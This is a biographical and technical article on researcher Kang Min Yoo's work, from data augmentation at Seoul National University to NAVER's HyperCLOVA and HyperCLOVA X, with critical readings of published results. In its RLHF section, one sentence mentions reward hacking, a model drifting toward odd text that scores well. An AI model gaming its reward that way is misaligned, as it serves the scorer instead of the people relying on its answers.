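# Kang Min Yoo: from Seoul National University to NAVER Cloud's HyperCLOVA X

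## Doctoral research at Seoul National University, to 2020

Kang Min Yoo (유강민, "Yoo Kang-min" in NAVER's English releases) is a South Korean researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. In July 2020 he joined NAVER, a South Korean internet company that runs a search portal and shopping, advertising and payment services. NAVER Cloud is its cloud-computing company. Yoo is first author of the 2024 technical report on HyperCLOVA X, NAVER's large Korean-centred language model. A language model is a program that learns from text to predict the next word or word fragment, which lets it write text.

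Yoo received his doctorate from Seoul National University in February 2020. The title page of his dissertation, *Deep Generative Data Augmentation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), lists his department as Computer Science and Engineering and his supervisor as Sang-goo Lee. According to dblp's bibliography *Kang Min Yoo*, Lee also co-authored Yoo's computing papers from 2014 to 2019, which range from databases to the classification of clothes in photographs, and the two were still publishing together in 2024. In NAVER's interview *Technology that opens a new world* (2024), Yoo described his doctoral subject as "finding better ways to create data with AI models".

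### Why generate training data

Today's language models get most of their ability from pretraining, an initial stage of training on a very large and varied body of text. Yoo's doctoral systems were much smaller and, apart from some ready-made word vectors, learned a single task from examples that people had labelled by hand. Such examples are expensive, and a network trained on too few tends to memorise them instead of learning the general pattern, which is called overfitting.

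Data augmentation enlarges a training set with artificial examples made from the real ones. With photographs this is easy, since a cropped or mirrored cat is still a cat. Text is more awkward. Yoo set two requirements: an artificial sentence must keep the label of the original, and it must be realistic. Swapping in synonyms can meet both, but needs a handmade dictionary. Inserting and deleting words at random needs no dictionary and often produces sentences that nobody would say. His alternative was to train a second network, a generator, to write new examples, and to mix them with the real ones. If p_d is the distribution of the real data and p̂ that of the generated data, the classifier then learns from

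p* = (1 / (1 + λ)) · p_d + (λ / (1 + λ)) · p̂

where λ is the number of artificial examples per real one.

The generator learns from the same few examples as the classifier, so it may have no extra information to offer. Yoo, Shin and Lee (2018) addressed this problem in *Data Augmentation for Spoken Language Understanding via Joint Variational Generation*. They argued that a dataset is a skewed sample of what people really say, and that a generator that copied it perfectly would copy the skew, so adding its output would gain nothing. They therefore sampled with some deliberate deviation from the data, in the hope of producing plausible sentences that the collectors had missed. The argument does not guarantee that these deviations lead towards real usage. The case for the method rests on experiments, and they called for more theory.

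### Requests that come with their labels

The 2018 paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, deals with the kind of request that people put to a voice assistant. A program has to find the intent of the request and label the words that carry details. An invented example in the style of ATIS, a standard collection of air-travel queries, would be:

| Word | show | flights | from | Boston | to | Denver | on | Monday |
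|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | none | none | none | departure city | none | arrival city | none | day |

An artificial example is useful only if its words, labels and intent (such as "find a flight") fit together, so Yoo and his co-authors generated them jointly.

Their generator is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a sentence w into a small region in a space of numbers, with a centre μ and a spread σ. The decoder takes a point z from that region and writes a sentence from it, word by word. Training pushes up the right-hand side of

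log p(w) ≥ E[log p(w | z)] − KL(q(z | w) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the original sentence from z. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it keeps the region q(z | w) close to a standard bell curve p(z). The regions therefore lie close together, and points near or between known sentences tend to decode into sentences too. In a film-review experiment in the dissertation, Yoo encoded "a warm, funny, engaging film" with its positive label switched to negative. The decoder produced "a bland, reluctant, thumbs down", which kept much of the sentence structure.

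For the assistant requests, the authors added one decoder for the word labels and one for the intent, both of which depend on z and the words. To make a new example, the program encodes a real request, such as the one about Denver. It then draws a point z from a bell curve centered on μ, with the spread reduced to 0.18σ so that the new request stays fairly close to the original. The word decoder might write "list flights from Boston to Dallas on Friday". The other two decoders add the most probable labels and intent, and the finished example joins the training set.

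To imitate a shortage of data, the authors cut the ATIS training set into pieces of about 128 or 498 requests. The labelling program was a plain LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. They compared their generator with an earlier, non-variational one that Gakuto Kurata, Bing Xiang and Bowen Zhou published in 2016. The scores below are F1 for the word labels, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed and wrong labels.

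| Real requests | No artificial data | Kurata's generator | Yoo's, z drawn from the standard bell curve | Yoo's, z drawn near real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 128 | 72.57 | 74.79 | 70.72 | 74.92 |
| about 498 | 88.28 | 89.13 | 86.90 | 89.27 |
| 4,478 | 95.34 | 95.20 | 94.91 | 95.51 |

Generated data clearly helped when real data were scarce. With 128 training requests, the share that the program got entirely right, including the intent, rose from 35.09 to 39.43 percent. On the full set the gain was not statistically significant. The fourth column shows the same generator with a different way of choosing z, and there the artificial data made results worse at every size. The lead over Kurata's generator is only 0.13 and 0.14 points on the two smaller sets. Most of the benefit seems to come from generating labelled requests, and rather little from the variational method.

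Yoo and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the gains came simply from the generator being the better labeller. Used as a labeller on the full set, it scored 94.44, below the plain LSTM. With a more elaborate labelling network, the gains held on most of the other collections they tried. They were largest on hard film-trivia questions, where fully correct answers rose from 24.0 to 27.4 percent. (The text reports the largest relative gain on a simpler set of film questions, but the figures in the table fit the trivia set.) One version of that network showed no gain in fully correct answers on Snips, a collection of assistant commands. The small ATIS sets did best with 10 to 20 artificial requests for each real one, although results at those ratios varied widely from run to run.

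A later paper on the same task, *Joint Text and Label Generation for Spoken Language Understanding* (2021), criticized the method for not using a pretrained language model and for needing a large dataset to train. The first criticism is right, but the second fits less well with the table, since the generators in the smallest test trained on only 128 requests and still helped. Still, a program that gets only four requests in ten entirely right is not very useful as an assistant, and pretraining offered a way to add knowledge that resampling 128 sentences could not.

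### Korean words and Chinese characters

Yoo had tried bringing in outside knowledge himself, on a small scale. Much Korean vocabulary comes from Chinese. Koreans now write these words in Hangul, an alphabet that records sound, but can also write them in Hanja, Chinese characters that carry meaning. *Don't Just Scratch the Surface* (Yoo, Kim and Lee, 2019), a paper for the EMNLP conference on language processing, used Hanja to improve Korean word vectors, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words. Yoo and Taeuk Kim, another member of the department, shared first authorship.

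Yoo and his co-authors started with a method that learns a word's vector by predicting the words around it, and builds that vector from the word's syllables and letters. They added the word's Hanja, which an automatic tagger identified. One word, for instance, contains 社會 ("society") and 型 ("type"). Each Hanja sequence had its own vector, initialized from vectors already trained on Chinese text.

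The new vectors cut the average error on analogy puzzles from 0.441 to 0.395. When the Hanja vectors started from random numbers, the error still fell to 0.409, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from knowing the characters and the rest from Chinese text. But agreement with human ratings of word similarity dropped from 0.671 to 0.633. The new vectors slightly improved a headline-writing model trained and tested on 840,205 Korean news articles, but accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive slipped from 83.16 to 82.25 percent. Yoo and colleagues suspected the tagger, which made mistakes on the reviews' chatty language. News prose also has more words of Chinese origin, so the method would be expected to help more there.

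### Whole dialogues

The last step of Yoo's doctoral work was to generate entire conversations. In dialogue state tracking, a program that books restaurants, for example, tracks what the user wants, such as a cheap place in the north of town, and updates this after every turn. Artificial data for this task are harder to make because the goals recorded at the seventh turn have to agree with what the user said at the first.

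*Variational Hierarchical Dialog Autoencoder for Dialog State Tracking Data Augmentation* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) extended the autoencoder to this case. One set of latent variables (the numbers called z above) represents the whole conversation. Each turn has four more sets, which the program fills in this order: the speaker, the speaker's goals, what the turn does (such as stating a preference or asking for a phone number), and the words. Each set depends on those before it and on a running summary of earlier turns. When the researchers decoded a point midway between a conversation about Mediterranean food and one about Indian food, they got a new conversation in which the user did not mind what type of food it was.

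Large autoencoders of this kind are prone to collapse. A strong decoder can often guess the next word from the previous ones alone, and training may settle into a state where z has no effect on the output. The authors' first remedy rests on a known identity:

average of KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x; z)

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information, the amount of information z contains about the dialogue x. Ordinary training reduces the whole left-hand side, and so also reduces the mutual information that keeps z useful. They therefore added I(x; z) back into the training objective for the conversation-level variables. They also used dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the decoder's input during training so that the decoder has to use z. They raised the dropout rate step by step, from 0.1 for the speaker to 0.51 for the words.

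The generator's training affected whether its dialogues helped or hurt the tracker. On a restaurant corpus called WoZ2.0, the strongest tracker got all the user's goals right in 88.7 percent of turns without artificial data (88.3 in the paper's appendix). Adding dialogues from a generator trained without either remedy lowered this to 84.1 percent, and adding dialogues from one trained with both raised it to 89.3. The stepped dropout rates made little difference, since a uniform rate of 0.5 gave 89.2.

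The main experiments used four corpora and three trackers, with one artificial dialogue for each real one. The trackers were a simple recurrent network and improved versions of two published systems, GLAD and GCE. Two of the columns below come from MultiWoZ, a corpus that covers several kinds of booking. DialEdit consists of spoken requests to edit images. The figures are the percentage of turns in which the tracker got every goal right, before and after augmentation.

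| Tracker | WoZ2.0 | DSTC2 | MultiWoZ restaurants | MultiWoZ hotels | DialEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 74.5 → 78.7 | 69.7 → 74.2 | 43.7 → 49.6 | 25.7 → 31.0 | 35.8 → 36.4 |
| GLAD, improved | 87.8 → 88.4 | 74.5 → 75.5 | 58.9 → 61.5 | 33.4 → 37.8 | 35.9 → 37.1 |
| GCE, improved | 88.7 → 89.3 | 74.8 → 76.0 | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.5 → 38.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 |

All fifteen figures went up, which is good evidence that the effect is real. But in Yoo and colleagues' table, three of the fifteen improvements are not marked as statistically significant, and several others pass only a loose threshold (p < 0.1). Their claim that the improvements are significant for every tracker and dataset is therefore slightly overstated.

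The simple network gained most on four of the five sets. In the assistant-request paper, the authors had reported that more complex models benefit more, so neither pattern looks like a general rule. The simple tracker may have gained more partly because it was erratic to begin with. On DSTC2, its score had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between runs, which the artificial dialogues reduced to 0.9.

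The dialogues varied in quality. In one sample, the system's turn begins "there are no cheap restaurants serving restaurants i have a seafood". The user answers "how about thai", but the generated labels include a request for a cheap restaurant that the user never made. Trackers still improved when trained on such data, so artificial data did not always need to be as realistic as Yoo had asked.

Three of the six authors, Franck Dernoncourt, Trung Bui and Walter Chang, were at Adobe Research in San Jose, California, and the other three were at Seoul National University. Adobe also supported the university with a gift, and Bui and Chang had helped create DialEdit. By the time the paper appeared at EMNLP in November 2020, trackers built on pretrained language models were doing well. The authors had left such models out of their study and named them as a next step. Yoo took that step at NAVER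 with GPT3Mix, a 2021 method in which a large language model writes the artificial examples.

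## Joining NAVER and the first HyperCLOVA, 2020 to 2022

Yoo joined NAVER's AI organisation in July 2020, five months after receiving his doctorate. In the 2024 interview, he told NAVER that the company had needed data augmentation technology at the time, which matched his dissertation. He joined its research group, NAVER AI Lab, and also worked for the Conversation team, which handled machine learning for chatbots, to apply his research to services. NAVER credited him with five years of work experience in that interview, although he had been there for just over three and a half.

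According to Yoo, his team began the HyperCLOVA project in September 2020. In Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, NAVER Cloud also dated the start of its heavy investment to that autumn. A few months earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Yoo said his colleagues agreed they needed to prepare for what was coming.

### Learning from the prompt

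Researchers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. GPT-3 could often manage without. A user could put a few worked examples into the prompt, add a new case and let the model continue the text. This is in-context learning. A prompt for judging film reviews might contain "A joy from start to finish: positive" and "Two hours I will never get back: negative", followed by "The ending ruined it:". The model's answer is whichever label it finds more probable as the next word. In the notation of *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), the model draws its answer ŷ from

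p(ŷ | d₁, …, d_K, x)

where each d is an example with its label and x is the new case. The parameters do not change, so the examples have no effect once they leave the prompt.

### A Korean counterpart to GPT-3

English made up 92.7 percent of GPT-3's training text, and Korean less than 0.02 percent of its characters. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented HyperCLOVA as a Korean model with the same basic design as GPT-3. Yoo is listed 21st of 37 authors and is affiliated with both the AI Lab and CLOVA, NAVER's AI division. His position in the list doesn't show which part he worked on.

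The team built HyperCLOVA in eight sizes, from 137 million to 82 billion parameters. Slides published by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, give its size as 204 billion, but the paper contains no results for a model that large. The training data contained 561.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 97 percent of them Korean. Almost half came from blogs, and much of the rest came from online communities, news, comments and NAVER's question-and-answer site. The team kept answers from that site only if the questioner had accepted them or certified experts such as doctors had written them. They also masked phone numbers and other personal details, and removed duplicates, spam and documents with too much swearing.

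Korean needed its own way of cutting text into tokens. The language attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, so 학교에서 ("at school") consists of 학교 ("school") and 에서 ("at"). GPT-3's method starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merges sequences that often occur together. A Korean syllable takes three bytes, and the merging can cross the boundary between a noun and its particle. Kim and colleagues therefore used a program to split sentences at these boundaries before applying the merging.

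They tested this on models with 1.3 billion parameters. Compared with the ordinary byte method, the new method raised the F1 score for sorting news headlines by topic from 48.32 to 58.67, and the share of exact answers to questions about a passage from 51.26 to 55.28 percent. A method based on whole characters scored only 23.94 on the headlines, partly because its vocabulary lacked some syllables, including one in the Korean word for "project". The new method made Korean-to-English translation slightly worse.

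The larger models were better at most tasks. The table compares three of them, which learned only from examples in the prompt, with smaller models that other researchers had trained for each task. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

| Task | Trained for the task | HyperCLOVA 1.3B | HyperCLOVA 13B | HyperCLOVA 82B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 89.66 | 83.90 | 87.86 | 88.16 |
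| Questions on a passage (exact answers) | 74.04 | 55.28 | 66.04 | 69.27 |
| News topics (F1) | 82.64 | 58.67 | 67.85 | 72.66 |
| Sentence similarity (F1) | 75.93 | 60.89 | 60.00 | 65.14 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 40.41 | 20.03 | 27.82 | 31.83 |
| Korean to English (BLEU) | 40.34 | 3.83 | 7.91 | 10.37 |

Kim and colleagues called the results state of the art, but this applies only among models that learn from the prompt. The largest HyperCLOVA trailed the specialised model on all six tasks, though it came close on film reviews, where its prompt held 70 examples. The team attributed the poor translation into English to the small share of English in the training text. They beat the specialised models on film reviews only by using p-tuning, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small set of numbers that go into the prompt. The 39-billion-parameter model then scored 93.0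 percent, against 91.1 for the best fine-tuned competitor.

HyperCLOVA's training collection held roughly 540 billion tokens. The models in the table trained on 150 billion tokens drawn from it, and the versions that NAVER staff used trained on 300 billion. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) mistakes the size of the collection for the amount used in training. It therefore compares 540 billion tokens with GPT-3's 300 billion and cites HyperCLOVA as early support for the later finding that developers should train smaller models on more text.

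Those staff used HyperCLOVA Studio, a web interface for writing prompts, partly for data augmentation. A designer typed in an intent such as "reservation inquiry", and the model generated sentences a customer might say. In a test with 20 intents, a classifier trained on 125 generated sentences per intent, and no real ones, reached 78.0 percent accuracy, so the generated text was useful where no real examples existed. Five real sentences per intent did better, at 83.0 percent.

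### GPT3Mix

Yoo's own project in these years, *GPT3Mix* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2021), was closely related. It used GPT-3 to write training data for a small classifier, which could then do the task without GPT-3. Unlike the generators from his doctoral work, a large language model has broad knowledge from pretraining, but it is slow and expensive to run, and only a limited number of examples fit into its prompt.

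The program picks two labelled examples at random and puts them into a prompt, under a line that describes the kind of text and label. GPT-3 then writes a new text, followed by its label. In one case the examples were "Laughably, irredeemably awful" (negative) and "Well-made but mush-hearted" (positive), and GPT-3 wrote "Groundbreaking, disturbing".

Instead of taking one label for the new review, the program looks at how probable GPT-3 finds each label word. Suppose it gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 and "negative" 0.10, with the remainder on irrelevant words. Dividing both by their sum yields 75 percent positive and 25 percent negative, the grades that this review in fact received. If q is the classifier's own estimate, training on the review then minimises

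−0.75 · log q(positive) − 0.25 · log q(negative)

which is lowest when the classifier also answers 75 to 25. It therefore learns how doubtful GPT-3 was, as well as which way it leaned.

Yoo and his co-authors simulated a shortage of data on seven classification tasks by keeping 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of each training set, and added ten artificial examples for each real one. The classifier was BERT, a pretrained model with 109 million parameters. These are its accuracies without and with GPT3Mix:

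| Share of real data | Average of seven tasks | Film reviews (SST-2) | New film reviews (RT20) | Question types (TREC6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4 → 69.2 | 57.1 → 78.0 | 50.9 → 57.1 | 32.1 → 47.7 |
| 0.3% | 63.9 → 75.6 | 65.6 → 84.9 | 51.4 → 65.0 | 40.7 → 57.8 |
| 1% | 75.5 → 79.2 | 82.0 → 87.7 | 57.9 → 75.4 | 67.0 → 60.5 |

Three older augmentation methods averaged within about two and a half points of the plain classifier. The improvement of "as much as 18.6%" that Yoo and colleagues reported is relative, and the largest gain in the averages is just under 12 points.

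GPT-3's pretraining data might have included the SST-2 reviews and even their sentiment labels. The team therefore collected RT20, 2,200 reviews of films released in 2020 or later, after GPT-3's data had been prepared. GPT3Mix improved accuracy on RT20 too. With only 15 reviews, 1% of the training set, it raised a classifier's accuracy from barely better than guessing to three out of four.

The method hurt performance on some tasks once there was more real data, as the last cell of the table shows. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, accuracy with GPT3Mix stayed between 68.5 and 68.7 percent at every data size and hardly varied between runs, which suggests that the classifier gave nearly every sentence the same label. The results were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When the team called the label "linguistic acceptability" instead of "grammar", accuracy at the smallest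 data size fell to 38.8 percent, far below the result without augmentation.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the graded labels. In a smaller experiment on SST-2, a classifier trained on 0.1 percent of the data scored 55.8 percent without artificial reviews, 61.6 percent with artificial reviews that carried a single label, and 71.2 percent with graded ones. GPT3Mix was thus largely a way of passing GPT-3's predictions on to a smaller model, and it can pass on GPT-3's biases too. Yoo and his co-authors warned that this could happen even when the real examples were unbiased, and that repeated rounds of generation could amplify the bias. They recommended debiased language models, filters on offensive words and human review.

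### Do the labels in a prompt have to be right?

Yoo's most frequent NAVER collaborator was Sang-Woo Lee, a co-author of GPT3Mix and one of the three lead authors of the HyperCLOVA paper. dblp lists six conference papers they wrote together in 2021 and 2022. Jung-Woo Ha, who also belonged to both the AI Lab and CLOVA, wrote four with Yoo, including one on chatbot replies and one on adapting compressed language models efficiently. Yoo also kept working with his old department. Taeuk Kim, his co-author on the Hanja paper, led a 2021 paper with him on sentence representations, and Hyunsoo Cho led one in 2022 on recognising inputs unlike the training data. Cho, Kim and Sang-Woo Lee joined Yoo and his former supervisor in a dispute about in-context learning.

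In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had replaced the labels of the examples in prompts with random ones, so a review that praised a film might be labelled "negative". Random labels would badly harm ordinary training, but across 26 datasets and six language models, each used in two ways, performance usually dropped by no more than five points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences often lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

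This claim mattered to Yoo because, if wrong labels did no harm, a prompt could safely contain artificial examples like those GPT3Mix produced. He and his co-authors tested the claim in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022). Junyeob Kim is first author of the May preprint, and Yoo is first author of the version at the EMNLP conference.

They objected that an average over many datasets hides large differences between them, and they introduced two measures to use on each dataset separately. Sensitivity is the slope β₁ of a straight line

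y = β₀ + β₁ · s

where s is the percentage of correct labels in the prompt and y the accuracy. The other measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio or GLER, is the share of the examples' benefit that disappears when the labels become random:

GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without examples)

Results on TREC, the question-type task, illustrate both measures. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 21.20 percent without examples, 42.60 with randomly labelled ones and 67.44 with correctly labelled ones. Correct labels therefore accounted for 24.84 points of the 46.24-point gain from examples, a GLER of 0.54. Accuracy rose from 34.84 percent when none of the labels were correct to 67.44 when all were, a slope of about 0.32.

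The average sensitivity over 17 datasets was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about three points for every ten percentage points of labels that the researchers corrupted. Sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, although lines fitted to the accuracies in the paper's appendix give 0.72 to 0.75 for that dataset. It was lowest on tasks that the models could hardly do. On pairs of medical questions, for example, GPT-NeoX scored about 50 percent whatever the labels were. Including such tasks in an average understates how much labels matter where in-context learning works.

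The hate-speech result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. GPT-NeoX scored 89.49 percent on that dataset without any examples, 85.01 with correctly labelled ones, and 89.49 again when the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples. A model that gave almost every text the most common label would score this way. Wrong labels changed the proportions of labels in the prompt and may have pushed the model towards a rare one. Yoo and his co-authors suspected this and repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label. Average sensitivity was then 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for the smaller GPT-J. TREC is a better example, because shuffling the labels cut GPT-NeoX's accuracy from 67.44 to 36.16 percent.

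Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Min and colleagues mostly emphasised results from the "channel" approach, which scores each label by how probable the text is given that label. Yoo's team mainly used the direct approach, which scores each label by how probable it is given the text. They found that the channel approach, longer task descriptions and a correction for the model's prior preference for certain labels all reduce sensitivity to incorrect labels. Min and colleagues had also seen GPT-J lose nearly ten points in classification when every label was wrong. Random labels are a milder test, because with two possible labels about half are still right.

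The claim that correct labels hardly matter is therefore not true in general, although it can hold for particular tasks and methods. Yoo and his co-authors accepted Min's other point, that features such as the example texts can matter even more than correct labels. They also showed that models can learn which labels go with which texts from the prompt alone. When they consistently replaced "positive" and "negative" with numbers or letters that revealed nothing about the task, the models still did better than with random labels. Later research has focused more on which examples to choose, which *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* treats as the most critical factor.

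## HyperCLOVA X, its technical report and its safety testing, 2023 to 2024

### After ChatGPT

The models in Yoo's work on in-context learning needed carefully written prompts, whereas ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, responded to ordinary requests. In the 2024 interview with NAVER, Yoo recalled that by the end of 2022 his team had nearly settled the basic structure of HyperCLOVA X, the successor to HyperCLOVA, but was "rather ignorant" of how such a model would help users.

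The missing step was instruction tuning, further training that makes a pretrained model follow requests written in everyday language. Without it, a model given "Write a letter to my landlord" might add another item to what looks like a to-do list instead of writing the letter.

In January 2023, Yoo urged his colleagues to build their own model with this ability. Korean users were rapidly taking up ChatGPT, and the team's greatest fear was that ChatGPT would outperform HyperCLOVA X in Korean. Yoo said he persuaded the organisation, which formed a task force that month. NAVER (2023) announced HyperCLOVA X at its developer conference on 27 February. On 24 August it launched services that used the model, and The Asia Business Daily covered the launch in *The Most Korean AI of Naver... "Won't Be Outdone by ChatGPT"*. The dates fit Yoo's story, but it is his own account and his employer published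 it, so it is weak evidence of how much the decision depended on him.

By early 2024, Yoo was working in NAVER Cloud's Foundation Research team, which tested new language-model techniques before HyperCLOVA X needed them. He named two, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and "Super-Distillation", that use spare computing capacity to let a model improve itself. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model might write twenty solutions to a maths problem. A program discards those with the wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. Distillation normally means training one model on another's output, which is largely what GPT3Mix did.

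Rejection sampling partly avoids the problem with the generators from Yoo's doctoral work, because checking the answers adds information that the model's own text lacks. Yoo's team had also begun to study knowledge transfer from larger to smaller models using Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that ranks kinds of learning from remembering facts to creating something new.

### Yoo's part in the technical report

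NAVER Cloud released the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* on 3 April 2024. Its title page names only the "HyperCLOVA X Team", but a list at the end credits several hundred people, including Yoo as Research Lead and as one of the technical writers. Hwaran Lee was Safety Lead, Sung Nako was Project Director, and Yoo's frequent co-author Sang-Woo Lee was one of the program leads. In a press release the next day, NAVER described Yoo as the leader responsible for the report. These titles don't show whether he devised any particular method in it.

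### How the team trained the model

The report covers two models, the larger HCX-L and the smaller HCX-S. NAVER did not disclose how many parameters they have. The pretraining text was one third Korean, one third program code and one third other languages, mostly English. HyperCLOVA's pretraining text had been almost entirely Korean. The team removed repetitive, very short and hateful documents and masked personal details, then included knowledge-rich documents more than once.

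As with HyperCLOVA, the team designed the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) around Korean word structure. It needed 676 tokens for an average Korean document, compared with 1,420 for GPT-4's tokenizer. Using fewer tokens reduces the computation needed to process Korean text and lets more of it fit into a prompt. The two tokenizers were about equal for English.

Instruction tuning came next. People wrote good answers to many requests, and the model learned to make each answer more probable, given the request. The team counted errors only on the answers, so the model did not learn to imitate the users.

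Such a model can still give false, harmful or unhelpful answers. The team therefore continued with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers instead of writing them. Their choices train a reward model, which scores answers and guides the rest of the training. The reward model began as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, with a new final layer that gives a single number. For a request x with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, its training minimises

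−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives a 73 percent chance that people prefer the first. The loss is then 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round it would be 1.31.

The language model then wrote answers and adjusted its parameters to raise

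r(x, y) − 0.04 · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the model in training and π₀ the instruction-tuned model from which it started. The second term penalises drift from π₀. An answer that is a hundred times as probable under π as under π₀ loses about 0.18 points. On average the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Yoo's autoencoders. Without this penalty, a model can drift towards odd text that scores well, a problem known as reward hacking.

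Some side effects remained. The model began to favour long answers, so the team collected more human feedback on overlong ones and stopped training early when results on tests of length and format got worse. The team also reduced the model's tendency to repeat itself by adding a penalty for repetition.

### KMMLU

Developers had often tested models' Korean with translated English exams, which contain translation errors and questions about American law or slang. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *KMMLU* from Korean exams instead. It has 35,030 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects, mostly from tests for professional licences. The researchers collected 371,002 questions automatically and removed duplicates and faulty items, leaving 243,777. For the test, they chose the questions that human candidates had most often got wrong.

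Some questions depend on local knowledge, such as how far an apartment building must stand from the road under the housing rules, while others, including those on mathematics, would make sense anywhere. Two of the researchers examined a random sample of 450 questions and judged that 20.4 percent required knowledge of Korea.

With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 59.95 percent, HCX-L 53.40, Google's Gemini Pro 50.18 and GPT-3.5 42.47. Guessing would yield 25. HyperCLOVA X outscored GPT-4 in Korean history, 44 percent to 35. Human candidates averaged 62.6 percent on the exams with available records, but that figure is not limited to the hard questions in the test.

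NAVER's press release of 27 February 2024, *HyperCLOVA X Outperforms Global AI Leaders in KMMLU Assessment*, gave a flattering picture of the results. HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, but GPT-4 scored 6.55 points higher overall. NAVER claimed a win over GPT-4 only on the Korea-specific questions, where its product page listed scores of 55.21 for HyperCLOVA X and 54.89 for GPT-4. If those questions made up a fifth of the test, or about 7,000 questions, each score would have a margin of error of more than one point, so the 0.32-point gap is not good evidence that either model was better.

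Yoo and three other NAVER Cloud employees are among KMMLU's nine authors. In its release, NAVER disclosed that it had helped develop the test, which it described as a tool for "impartial assessments", but it did not mention Yoo. The main scores show no sign of favouritism. The questions came from public exams, the researchers published them, and a competitor's model scored highest.

One secondary result is more open to doubt. On a set of harder questions, HyperCLOVA X improved from 17.06 to 27.11 percent when it reasoned step by step before answering, while a newer version of GPT-4 fell from 30.52 to 25.28. Son and colleagues saw this as a sign that non-Korean models struggle to produce reliable explanations in Korean. But they had used HyperCLOVA X and GPT-4 to draft the worked reasoning in the prompts, which may have suited those models' styles. They also selected the harder questions because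 at least one of four models, including these two, had got them wrong.

### Korean, English and translation

The scores here date from early 2024 and are of little use for judging NAVER's newer models, such as the one in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026). The table compares HyperCLOVA X with GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B and EEVE, a smaller open model with extra Korean training. HAE-RAE tests Korean vocabulary, history and reading, and KoBigBench is NAVER's own collection of Korean tasks. The last three tests are in English. GPT-4's KMMLU score comes from Son and colleagues, who used an older version of the model.

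| Test | HCX-S | HCX-L | EEVE 10.8B | LLaMA 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 43.23 | 53.40 | 43.36 | 40.28 | 59.95 |
| HAE-RAE | 77.89 | 84.14 | 73.28 | 57.80 | 65.60 |
| KoBigBench | 64.08 | 78.68 | 63.65 | 48.69 | 78.38 |
| MMLU | 56.59 | 67.98 | 63.31 | 69.27 | not tested |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.25 | 53.51 | 50.50 | 53.33 | 64.26 |
| AGIEval | 42.39 | 53.25 | 50.04 | 52.39 | 60.00 |

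HCX-L clearly outperformed the open models and other Korean models in Korean, and was about equal to LLaMA 2 70B in English. The team also called its bilingual ability "on par with GPT-4", because HCX-L averaged 67.39 over four tests and GPT-4 averaged 67.06. HCX-L led GPT-4 by 9.4 points in Korean but trailed it by about nine in English. The Korean lead came almost entirely from HAE-RAE. The team left KMMLU out of this comparison, citing limits on its access to closed models, although GPT-4's score was already public. Including it would have cut the Korean lead to about 4 points.

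Other tests also showed HCX-L's strength on Korean material. On questions about Korean popular culture, politics and tradition, it scored 83.29 percent against 68.01 for LLaMA 2 70B. In a test of Korean conversation, LLaMA 2 70B wrote about 98 percent of its replies in English. On general trivia from English-language sources, HCX-L scored 63.58 percent against 75.62 for LLaMA 2 70B, which the team attributed to a lack of knowledge about Western culture. HCX-L did well on school arithmetic, scoring 81.65 percent.

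HyperCLOVA X was much more competitive at translation than HyperCLOVA, which had done poorly. The next scores are from xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and are given here out of 100.

| Direction | HCX-L | GPT-4 | Google's translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean | 93.84 | 88.97 | 89.05 |
| Korean to English | 95.23 | 95.32 | 94.64 |
| Japanese to Korean | 90.26 | 90.20 | 83.25 |
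| Korean to Japanese | 90.09 | 89.03 | 82.87 |
| Chinese to Korean | 88.75 | 88.80 | 86.15 |
| Korean to Chinese | 77.01 | 83.84 | 85.45 |

HCX-L clearly outperformed GPT-4 only when translating from English to Korean. It was well behind when translating from Korean to Chinese. NAVER's product page omitted all three directions from Korean, including Korean to Chinese.

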